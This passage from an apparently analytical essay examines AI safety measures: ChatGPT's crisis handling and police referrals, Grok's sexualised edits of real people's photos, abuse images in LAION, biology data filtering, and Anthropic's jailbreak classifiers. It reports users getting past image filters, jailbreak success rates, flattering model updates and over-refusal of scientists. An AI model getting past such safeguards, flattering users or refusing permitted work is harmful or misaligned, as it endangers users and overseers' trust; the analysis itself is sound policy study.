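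No verdict is expected soon in the Raine case, which is listed as a related case in a coordination order from the Superior Court of California (2026). A judge combined 12 such lawsuits in February 2026 and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years.

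### How many users are in crisis, and how much the models improved

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count and that its estimates may change a lot.

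The same publication reports how much a new version of GPT-5 improved. Clinicians compared its answers with GPT-4o's, and an automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

| | Weekly users who show signs | Fall in bad answers since GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
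| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores imply that bad answers fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, much more than the clinicians found. The clinicians would be expected to find the larger drop, since their baseline was GPT-4o, which was older and, by OpenAI's account, worse than the August model. The questions may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that the automated test checks whether answers follow OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company had also used in training. Clinicians apply their own judgment, and any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. Their figures are nevertheless more reliable, and they still show a large improvement.

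OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long chats about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the newer test must have been harder, and the earlier system could have responded safely on it at most two thirds of the time. Long conversations were therefore still a technical problem in 2026, though the problem was shrinking.

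Part of the 2026 improvement came from "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious risk. With the notes, safe responses to risks that emerged over several chats improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes, so C, the cost to OpenAI, seems low. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some users may be wrongly recorded as having said something worrying.

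KTNV mentions a 2025 study by outside researchers that concluded that AI chatbots' responses to questions about suicide needed to be fixed. Researchers at M.I.T. later found that the newer ChatGPT model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though real people may be harder to read. The 2026 experiments on flattery measured its effect on ordinary users, not on people in crisis.

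### When to alert the police

OpenAI already sent threats against other people to human reviewers, so the argument in those cases is about what the reviewers were instructed to do. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the same user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

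At the time of the ban, OpenAI alerted the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

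OpenAI failed to detect the second account, but poor detection does not explain its decision not to call the police, since its system had found the chats and people had read them. O'Leary's letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned could have brought the first account back to its attention. The work required would have depended on the number of bans, which the letter does not give.

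The old threshold for reporting users to the police is hard to justify unless visits almost never prevent attacks or do much more damage than in the example below, though hindsight may make it look worse than it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 10,000, and a visit prevents one planned attack in 20. Reporting a user who is planning an attack then prevents an expected 500 units of harm, so reporting makes sense whenever the chance that a user is planning one is above about 0.2%. If police visits also frighten other users out of seeking help, raising the harm of each needless visit to 10 units, the threshold becomes about 2%. Both figures are far below what most people would call credible and imminent.

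It isn't clear that a call to the police would have helped. Local police already knew the shooter, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. One more report might have changed nothing. But the police had information that OpenAI lacked when it tried to judge whether the chats were a credible threat. Violent chats are much stronger evidence when they come from someone whose guns the police once took away than when they come from an unknown user.

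British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's reviewers had recommended a referral and its leadership had refused. No court had tested these allegations when the province sued. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has declined to give the province the chats. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the decision about the referral was reasonable on the evidence available in June 2025. OpenAI has also asked a court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

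### Privacy, false alarms and people who want to talk

Human review of everyone who seems suicidal would be expensive. If a classifier caught 90% of the 1.2 million people who seem suicidal each week, by OpenAI's estimate, and wrongly flagged 1% of other users, it would flag about 9 million people a week, of whom only 12% would be at risk. At five minutes and $2.50 per case, reviewing them would take almost 19,000 full-time staff and cost about $1.2 billion a year. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cost would fall to roughly $240 million.

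Cost is a serious objection to having people review every case, but not to having them review the few users whom the system flags 20 times a week, or to automatic responses. Eight million needless police visits would be catastrophic, but eight million people who see a helpline number they don't need lose only a few seconds each.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* says many users were outraged when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report threats to the police. Axios cites the opposite complaint from Laura Reiley, whose daughter had used ChatGPT as a therapist before dying by suicide. Reiley asked whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm. If people expect a police visit, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few of them will confide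 in nobody. OpenAI's refusal to report self-harm to the police is therefore easier to defend than its failure to do anything else with the scores.

Forced endings have a similar drawback, because someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call may be safer in a conversation than out of one, provided the chatbot's responses are safe. Messages to a relative avoid this problem because the conversation can continue. In *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, OpenAI promised a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, and noted that parents who use its controls already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. Both features must be set up in advance, and Instagram's experience with opt-in settings suggests that few people will do so. Notifying a parent can also go badly if the parent is the cause of the distress.

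OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter protections and parental controls, in August 2026. It calls its protections for young people "industry-leading", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states that sued the company in October 2026 allege that some of its protections are easy to get around, Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

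Nobody in early 2025 could make a chatbot fully reliable over thousands of messages. But a provider that knows its model becomes less safe in long chats can shorten them for the users at greatest risk. It could have made a 16-year-old with 20 flagged messages in a week start a fresh chat, moved him to a more careful model, or asked a person to read the exchange. OpenAI says its model behaves better in short exchanges, so even a fresh chat might have helped, though the restriction would have annoyed a very small share of users. Lack of demand for safeguards seems to have been the main obstacle to protecting these heavily flagged users, while protecting the many people in distress whose messages never score highly still required better techniques.

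## Misuse filters that some AI developers use and others do not

It takes some guesswork to say what would have helped OpenAI's heavily flagged users. Other kinds of misuse require less guesswork, because several developers faced the same problem and only some of them adopted a measure against it. If one developer runs a filter with acceptable drawbacks and a rival with similar resources does not, the rival probably has the necessary technique. This inference is weaker when the products differ. A company that releases open-weight models can't screen requests on other people's computers, and a company whose model can provide little information about viruses gains little from screening questions about them.

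### Sexualised images of real people

An image generator can stop a request at several points. A prompt filter is a classifier that rejects requests such as an instruction to undress someone. If the user uploads a photo, another check can look for a real person or a child and apply stricter rules. An output filter checks the finished picture in the same way. If the prompt and output filters each missed one bad request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one in 100 would get through. In practice the mistakes overlap, so more would get through.

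By 2025, OpenAI and Google both prohibited sexualised images of real people without their consent and had filters to enforce the rule. But Wired reported in December 2025 that users had got past the filters and made both companies' chatbots alter ordinary photos of women to show them in bikinis.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had much weaker limits. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It did so over nine days, according to The Decoder's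 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reached a similar figure for women and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children. That estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction.

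The centre's definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. It counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not look at the prompts, so its total includes pictures of people who do not exist. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but some of them may fall outside the legal definition. Part of the contrast with OpenAI and Google also arises because Grok's pictures appeared on a public network, where researchers could count them, while ChatGPT and Gemini return theirs in private.

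X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not block any kind of picture. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. Engadget reported later that month that the separate Grok app apparently still allowed such edits. At the average rate reported by the centre, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

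False positives are a weak argument against low thresholds here, although they were a serious one in content moderation. An output filter that caught 90% of the sexualised images and wrongly blocked 5% of the others would have stopped 2.7 million sexualised images and about 80,000 harmless ones.

Musk wrote in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it refused to produce anything illegal. But many of the complaints concerned bikinis, underwear and sexual poses, not nudity. xAI knew how to build filters, since its model card for Grok 4, published in August 2025, lists filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

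xAI could also afford guardrails, since it announced a $20 billion funding round that same January. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her view, xAI removed its guardrails or never built them for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value".

A demand constraint is the most likely explanation, and the comparison with rivals makes the evidence for it stronger than in most of the earlier cases. But no published memo shows why xAI launched the feature without better filters, whereas Meta's staff left a long written record of their reasons. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covers an investigation that found such deepfakes on the platform in June. Some of them may have been technically hard to stop.

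### How regulators responded to Grok

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026, two days before the technical restrictions. On 3 February it determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Online Safety Act does not cover a standalone chatbot that makes illegal images in a private exchange, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

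Ofcom's case against X was still open on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed the fault immediately. A fine could reach 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

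The European Union has gone further by banning AI systems that produce such images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* states that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still online that day. The fines give xAI a good reason to keep its filters, but an anonymous site with no European office may ignore them.

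Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". When she wrote in December, the Commission had not decided its case against X over Grok.

### Abuse images in training data

Filters on requests work only while the developer runs the model. Removing harmful material from the training data changes the model itself, so that protection remains when someone else runs it.

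In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected child abuse images among the links. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

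When LAION built its dataset, a method for finding known abuse images already existed. Online platforms had been checking uploads against the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of such images for over a decade. LAION withdrew the dataset after Thiel's report, and in August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched child protection organisations' lists of abuse images. LAION removed fewer than one link in 2 million, so it lost a negligible amount of useful data.

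The technique was therefore available, and computing cost probably wasn't an obstacle. But child protection organisations guard their lists closely, so a small nonprofit has to persuade one of them to help. LAION's own automated filters missed these images. LAION most likely didn't use the stronger check because nobody it had to answer to was asking for it before Thiel's report, though no internal record confirms this.

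The cleaned list did not fix models already trained on the old one. Hash-matching also misses new images, and a generator trained without abuse images may still be able to produce them from other material in its training data. Developers therefore need output filters as well. Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit that has since accused xAI of training Grok on abuse material. If true, the allegation would be serious, given how long developers have been able to screen training data for such material.

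### Filtering dangerous biology before training

Removing dangerous knowledge from text is harder, because no organisation keeps a list of every document that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether an automatic filter that uses little compute could remove this knowledge well enough.

The filter has two stages. The first is a simple search for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those it rates as dangerous. In the last phase of training, the search flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the filter removed 5% of all documents.

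Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. It used 80 specialised chips for a day and a half, which would cost about $7,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full dataset and the others on data filtered to remove risky biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of that material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the material back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

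That durability matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the comparatively harmless dataset they used cost its makers over $200,000.

Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact that a document or search tool supplies, and no defence in the study withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse.

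Tests of these models only partly address the Frontier Model Forum's worry that a strict filter would remove biology that doctors need. The models were too weak to show whether a filtered frontier model would be a worse research assistant, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of that.

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biology content from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta and Anthropic among the other companies that had mentioned filtering by then. None of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filters were.

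Until 2025, a developer could reasonably have said that filtering training data was unproven, because nobody had shown it to work on a model of useful size. That excuse is weaker now. But filtering is cheap only if the developer does it before training. A company that leaves the decision until just before release would have to pay to train its model again, which makes the measure unaffordable.

### Classifiers for weapons-related requests

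Companies that run their own models can also screen conversations. Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, starts with written rules about what the model may discuss. The rules allow Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemical weapons. Anthropic has a language model write example conversations based on these rules, then trains the classifiers on them.

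Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype filter blocked too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation. The improved version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The accompanying paper of the same name reports that the improved version raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

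*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that these costs limited how widely Anthropic could use the system, and describes three changes. First, the new classifier judges each answer together with its question, which makes disguised requests easier to recognise but increases the computation needed for screening by half. Second, a classifier that needs less computation checks every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones. Third, this first check reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

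The second change cuts the cost of checking exchanges by more than half. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the accurate one and passes on about 10% of traffic to it. If the accurate classifier costs 3 units per exchange, using it alone on 100 exchanges costs 300 units. Running the cheap one first costs 100 units, plus 30 for the 10 exchanges it passes on, for a total of 130.

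The table compares the four systems. The two middle cost figures are rough estimates from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues give.

| | First version | Question and answer together | Cheap check added | Reused calculations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 36% | About 7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | None given | None given | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5 |

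The last figure in the bottom row comes from a single weakness in 198,000 attempts, so the apparent gain over the previous two systems could easily be luck. But the three later systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. The reduction in cost is far larger than any plausible error. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the annual cost of screening would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

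Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is the clearest example so far of research removing a drawback of a safety measure. It reports a 0.05% refusal rate over a month of real traffic. A company that declined to run the first version because of its drawbacks would have a much weaker excuse for declining the latest one. Anthropic had some reason of its own to accept those drawbacks earlier, since it turned on stricter protections, including classifiers, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

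An average refusal rate does not show who gets refused. Refusing one harmless request in 2,000 matters little to most people, but the refusals fall mainly on biologists and chemists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic must have judged most of the earlier blocks unnecessary, so the newer technique had not made the threshold easy to choose.

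The benefit is harder to measure than the cost. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. It blocked them, although no law required it to (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). But the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). The blocks may have prevented a catastrophe or delayed some vaccine research. Given how many people a biological weapon could kill, even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify a 1% increase in running costs.

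Other companies run similar systems. OpenAI described a two-stage monitor for biology when it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and Grok 4's model card lists xAI's weapons filters. Companies with very different attitudes to content have therefore adopted much the same measure. xAI filtered requests about weapons months before it seriously restricted the undressing of real people. The two filters need different classifiers, but a company able to build one could have built or bought the other.

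Meta publishes a safety classifier called Llama Guard for people who run open-weight models themselves, but, as with watermarks, nobody can make them use it.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which compares companies' overall safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey that was optional for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

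Meta is richer than Anthropic, so the gap between the top three and the rest suggests that at least some of the others could have afforded better practice. But companies get higher grades in the index for disclosing more, so one that has good filters and discloses little about them will score badly. The experts also combine very different things, from whistleblowing policies to test results, into one letter grade, and another panel might weigh them differently. The grades that Stelling and colleagues gave to written safety policies have a similar weakness, because they cover what companies promise rather than what they do.

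A general grade also reveals little about a particular measure. xAI received a D less than a month before the Grok episode, but Meta and DeepSeek had the same grade and no comparable episode followed at either company. To determine which constraint is the limiting one, it would be more useful to send the same requests to every company's model and publish the share that each wrongly answered and the share it wrongly refused.

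### The value of less restricted models

Developers that filter less can give good reasons for it. Open-weight models let researchers study how the models work, let people use them without a subscription they can't afford, and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. O'Brien and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards for such models, acknowledge all these benefits. A 23.7% increase in running costs might also have ruined a small company that competes with Anthropic, and that company's models might have been too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

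These arguments are strong against broad biology filters, which can obstruct the people who develop treatments and defences. They are much weaker against filters that block edits undressing real people. It's hard to name research that depends on such edits, and a company can refuse them while still allowing erotic fiction and images of invented adults. Offering the least restricted generator might attract some users from competitors, but that would benefit the company and hardly society.

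For biology, a developer could reduce the conflict by giving some users more access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous material out of its model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the model to the database only for users it trusts. That would preserve much of the value for legitimate research. But somebody would have to vet the users, and a student at a little-known university would probably have more trouble getting approved than a professor at Stanford. It also wouldn't work for open-weight models.

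## How organisations decide against a measure that works

Two companies with the same technique can make different choices, because a measure needs approval inside each company before it reaches users. Organisations often reject a measure without anyone having to decide that the harm it would reduce is acceptable. The engineers who build the measure, the analysts who report its effect on the company's metrics, and the manager who declines to take responsibility for a loss may all be doing their jobs well.

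### From proposal to launch

The details vary between large technology firms, but a proposal usually starts with a small team that has noticed a problem and built something to reduce it. The team runs an A/B test for a few weeks and takes the results to a launch review. There, product managers and analysts check whether the change reduced the problem. They also check a list of protected metrics, such as daily users, time spent and revenue, which no launch should noticeably reduce. The team can normally go ahead if those hold steady, but if one falls, someone senior has to accept the loss before the change can launch.

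Companies have good reason to protect metrics, because small losses add up. If each of 20 launches reduced use by 1%, the company would lose 18% of its use, though no single team would have done much damage. But protecting metrics also penalises safety measures that work by reducing use. A break reminder succeeds only if people spend less time on the app, so its success counts as a loss in a review that protects time spent. Instagram's refusal to make Take a Break a default followed this pattern.

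Approving a measure with drawbacks also requires a named person to answer for them, but nobody has to sign off on leaving things as they are. A manager with a target for daily users will notice a fall within weeks and ask who caused it. There is no equivalent target for preventing harm. British police chiefs were in a similar position when they reversed an increase in their match threshold, since detectives could count the leads they had lost. Reviews can also fail by approving a change they should have stopped. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update because its test results were good, even though its expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about it.

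### What an A/B test can detect

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

users, where σ is the standard deviation of whatever the company is measuring. For an event that happens to very few people, σ² is roughly the event's rate. The table applies the formula to an invented measure that reduces time spent by 1% and a rare, serious harm by 20%.

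| | Time spent | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal level | 30 minutes a day (σ = 40) | 1 user in 100,000 per month |
| Change to detect | 0.3 minutes | 1 user in 500,000 |
| Users needed in each group | About 284,000 | About 40 million |

A month-long test with 300,000 users in each group would probably detect the fall in time spent. There would also be about 3 cases of serious harm in the unchanged group and 2.4 in the group with the measure, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet on a platform with a billion users, the measure would prevent 2,000 cases a month. The reviewers would see a statistically significant fall in time spent and "no detectable benefit", a phrase that is easy to read as "no benefit".

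The example makes the test look better than it is, because it assumes that the company learns of every case. If the company learns of only one in ten, each group needs 400 million users. A month-long test of any size will also miss an eating disorder that takes two years to develop.

Companies can reduce the imbalance by tracking a more common event that leads to the harm. If 5% of users receive an unwanted sexual message each month and a measure prevents a fifth of these messages, a test with about 7,600 users in each group is enough to detect the effect, provided the company can count the messages reliably. Reviewers then have a figure for the measure's benefit as well as its effect on use, as Meta had for private accounts. A company that tracks only use is therefore partly responsible for not knowing the benefit. But a team whose measure does nothing can also blame the sample size, so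 reviewers are right to be wary of that explanation.

### The employees who argue for safety measures

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 responsible AI practitioners from 19 organisations. Most said their employers acted on responsible AI only after outside pressure, such as bad press or a customer's complaint. They also had trouble expressing the value of their work in the metrics their companies used to judge products.

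*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. They struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and to quantify ethics for managers who were rewarded for improving metrics. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because a colleague who had agreed to a fix might be on another team by the time it was ready. Raising a concern was also a personal risk, especially for employees from marginalised groups.

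Both samples are small and consist of people with reason to think their employers should have listened to them more. Neither study could check whether the proposals were good, and a manager who turned one down might have described it very differently. But Instagram's internal documents, which became public through lawsuits rather than interviews, show much the same pattern.

The more recent *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic did adopt a measure, using classifiers to block weapons-related requests. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep running costs down. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same checks. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. Karnofsky, who advised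 on Anthropic's safety policy and later led its revision, believes the company would not have managed this without a written policy that made it everyone's goal. He is defending his own work, and he admits he is unsure the result was worth the effort. But his explanation is plausible, because employees asking for something the leadership has publicly promised don't have to argue for it from scratch each time.

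### Project Mercury

A company can also stop before it finds out how much harm there is. In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure what its apps do to people. According to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, Meta and its partner, the research firm Nielsen, planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with others who used the apps as usual. Meta would combine surveys with its own logs and data from people's phones to study well-being, polarisation, news consumption and daily social life. Meta's staff considered the design much better than that of the outside research.

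In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts' brief gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences. Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg asked whether the media could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

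Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The flaw is real, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and someone who has spent two years reading that it is bad for people may expect to feel better and report that they do. But Meta could have foreseen this when it designed the study. Instead of stopping at the pilot, it could also have tested the objection by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether those who expected no benefit improved as much as those who expected one.

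Saying that Meta "buried" the pilot is still too simple, because in autumn 2020 the company was also working with outside academics on a larger experiment in which people deactivated their accounts before the American election. Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of users' emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations. Those participants also knew what they had given up, so the same objection applies, but the pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect. The average effect was much smaller than the comparison with tobacco suggests.

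Meta was less open about other findings. A 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use", meaning roughly that they felt unable to control their use and that it damaged their sleep, work or relationships. Another 55% had a mild form. The districts allege that Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use of any kind. Meta revised the questions in 2019, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and got 12.5%, which it never published. Researchers can reasonably disagree about where a problem begins, but the 3.1% figure left out the mild cases, so it was not an upper bound.

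Meta's researchers also learned that their work could be used against both the company and them. After the 2021 leak, Meta released copies of their slides with notes that played down the findings, and one researcher begged the company to "stop throwing your researchers under the bus". When Meta planned a study of teenagers in 2023, an employee objected to a catchy acronym because it would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". As with tests of protective defaults, studying harm can give a company's opponents evidence against it. Critics who treat every internal study as an admission of guilt make companies less likely to run more.

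### Safety as a collective action problem

Even a manager convinced by the evidence may fear that adopting the measure will benefit a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analysed this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. If one company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, its rivals fall behind unless they cut theirs too. If they all do, they may end up in the same competitive positions as before, with more dangerous products.

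The table gives invented payoffs for two firms, with Firm A's first in each cell.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A rushes | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Firm A gets more by rushing whether or not Firm B rushes. It gets 8 instead of 6 if Firm B doesn't rush, and 2 instead of 0 if Firm B does. The same is true of Firm B, so both rush and get 2, although each would have got 6 if neither had rushed.

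Suppose customers start to abandon a firm that rushes when they have a careful alternative, which lowers the payoff for rushing alone from 8 to 4. If Firm A thinks Firm B will be careful with probability p, being careful is now worth 6p and rushing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so Firm A should be careful if p is above 50%. The outcome now depends on trust between the firms, which didn't matter in the original game. In that game, a fine of 3 for rushing, or a technique that cut the cost of being careful by 3, would make being careful the better choice even without trust.

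Askell and colleagues identify five things that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety. One is confidence that the other firm will cooperate. The other four are payoffs: a large gain when both firms are careful, a small loss for a firm that is careful alone, a small gain for one that rushes alone, and a bad outcome when both rush. They think established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make carelessness expensive. Buyers of AI systems, however, often can't judge how safe a product is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

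Askell and colleagues assume that being first is a considerable advantage, but acknowledge that this may be wrong, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, in order to study a bad case. Real companies interact repeatedly and can punish one another for cheating, so cooperation should be easier than it appears from the table, although a company can't always tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

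Competition is a good explanation for OpenAI's refusal to adopt its watermark, because users said they might leave for a rival without one, but it doesn't explain the refusal by the British police, who don't compete for customers. The model also applies only if the firms prefer the outcome in which both are careful. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders and neither firm minds, they have no reason to agree to be careful.

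### Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to justify weakening its rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a capability before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent ones.

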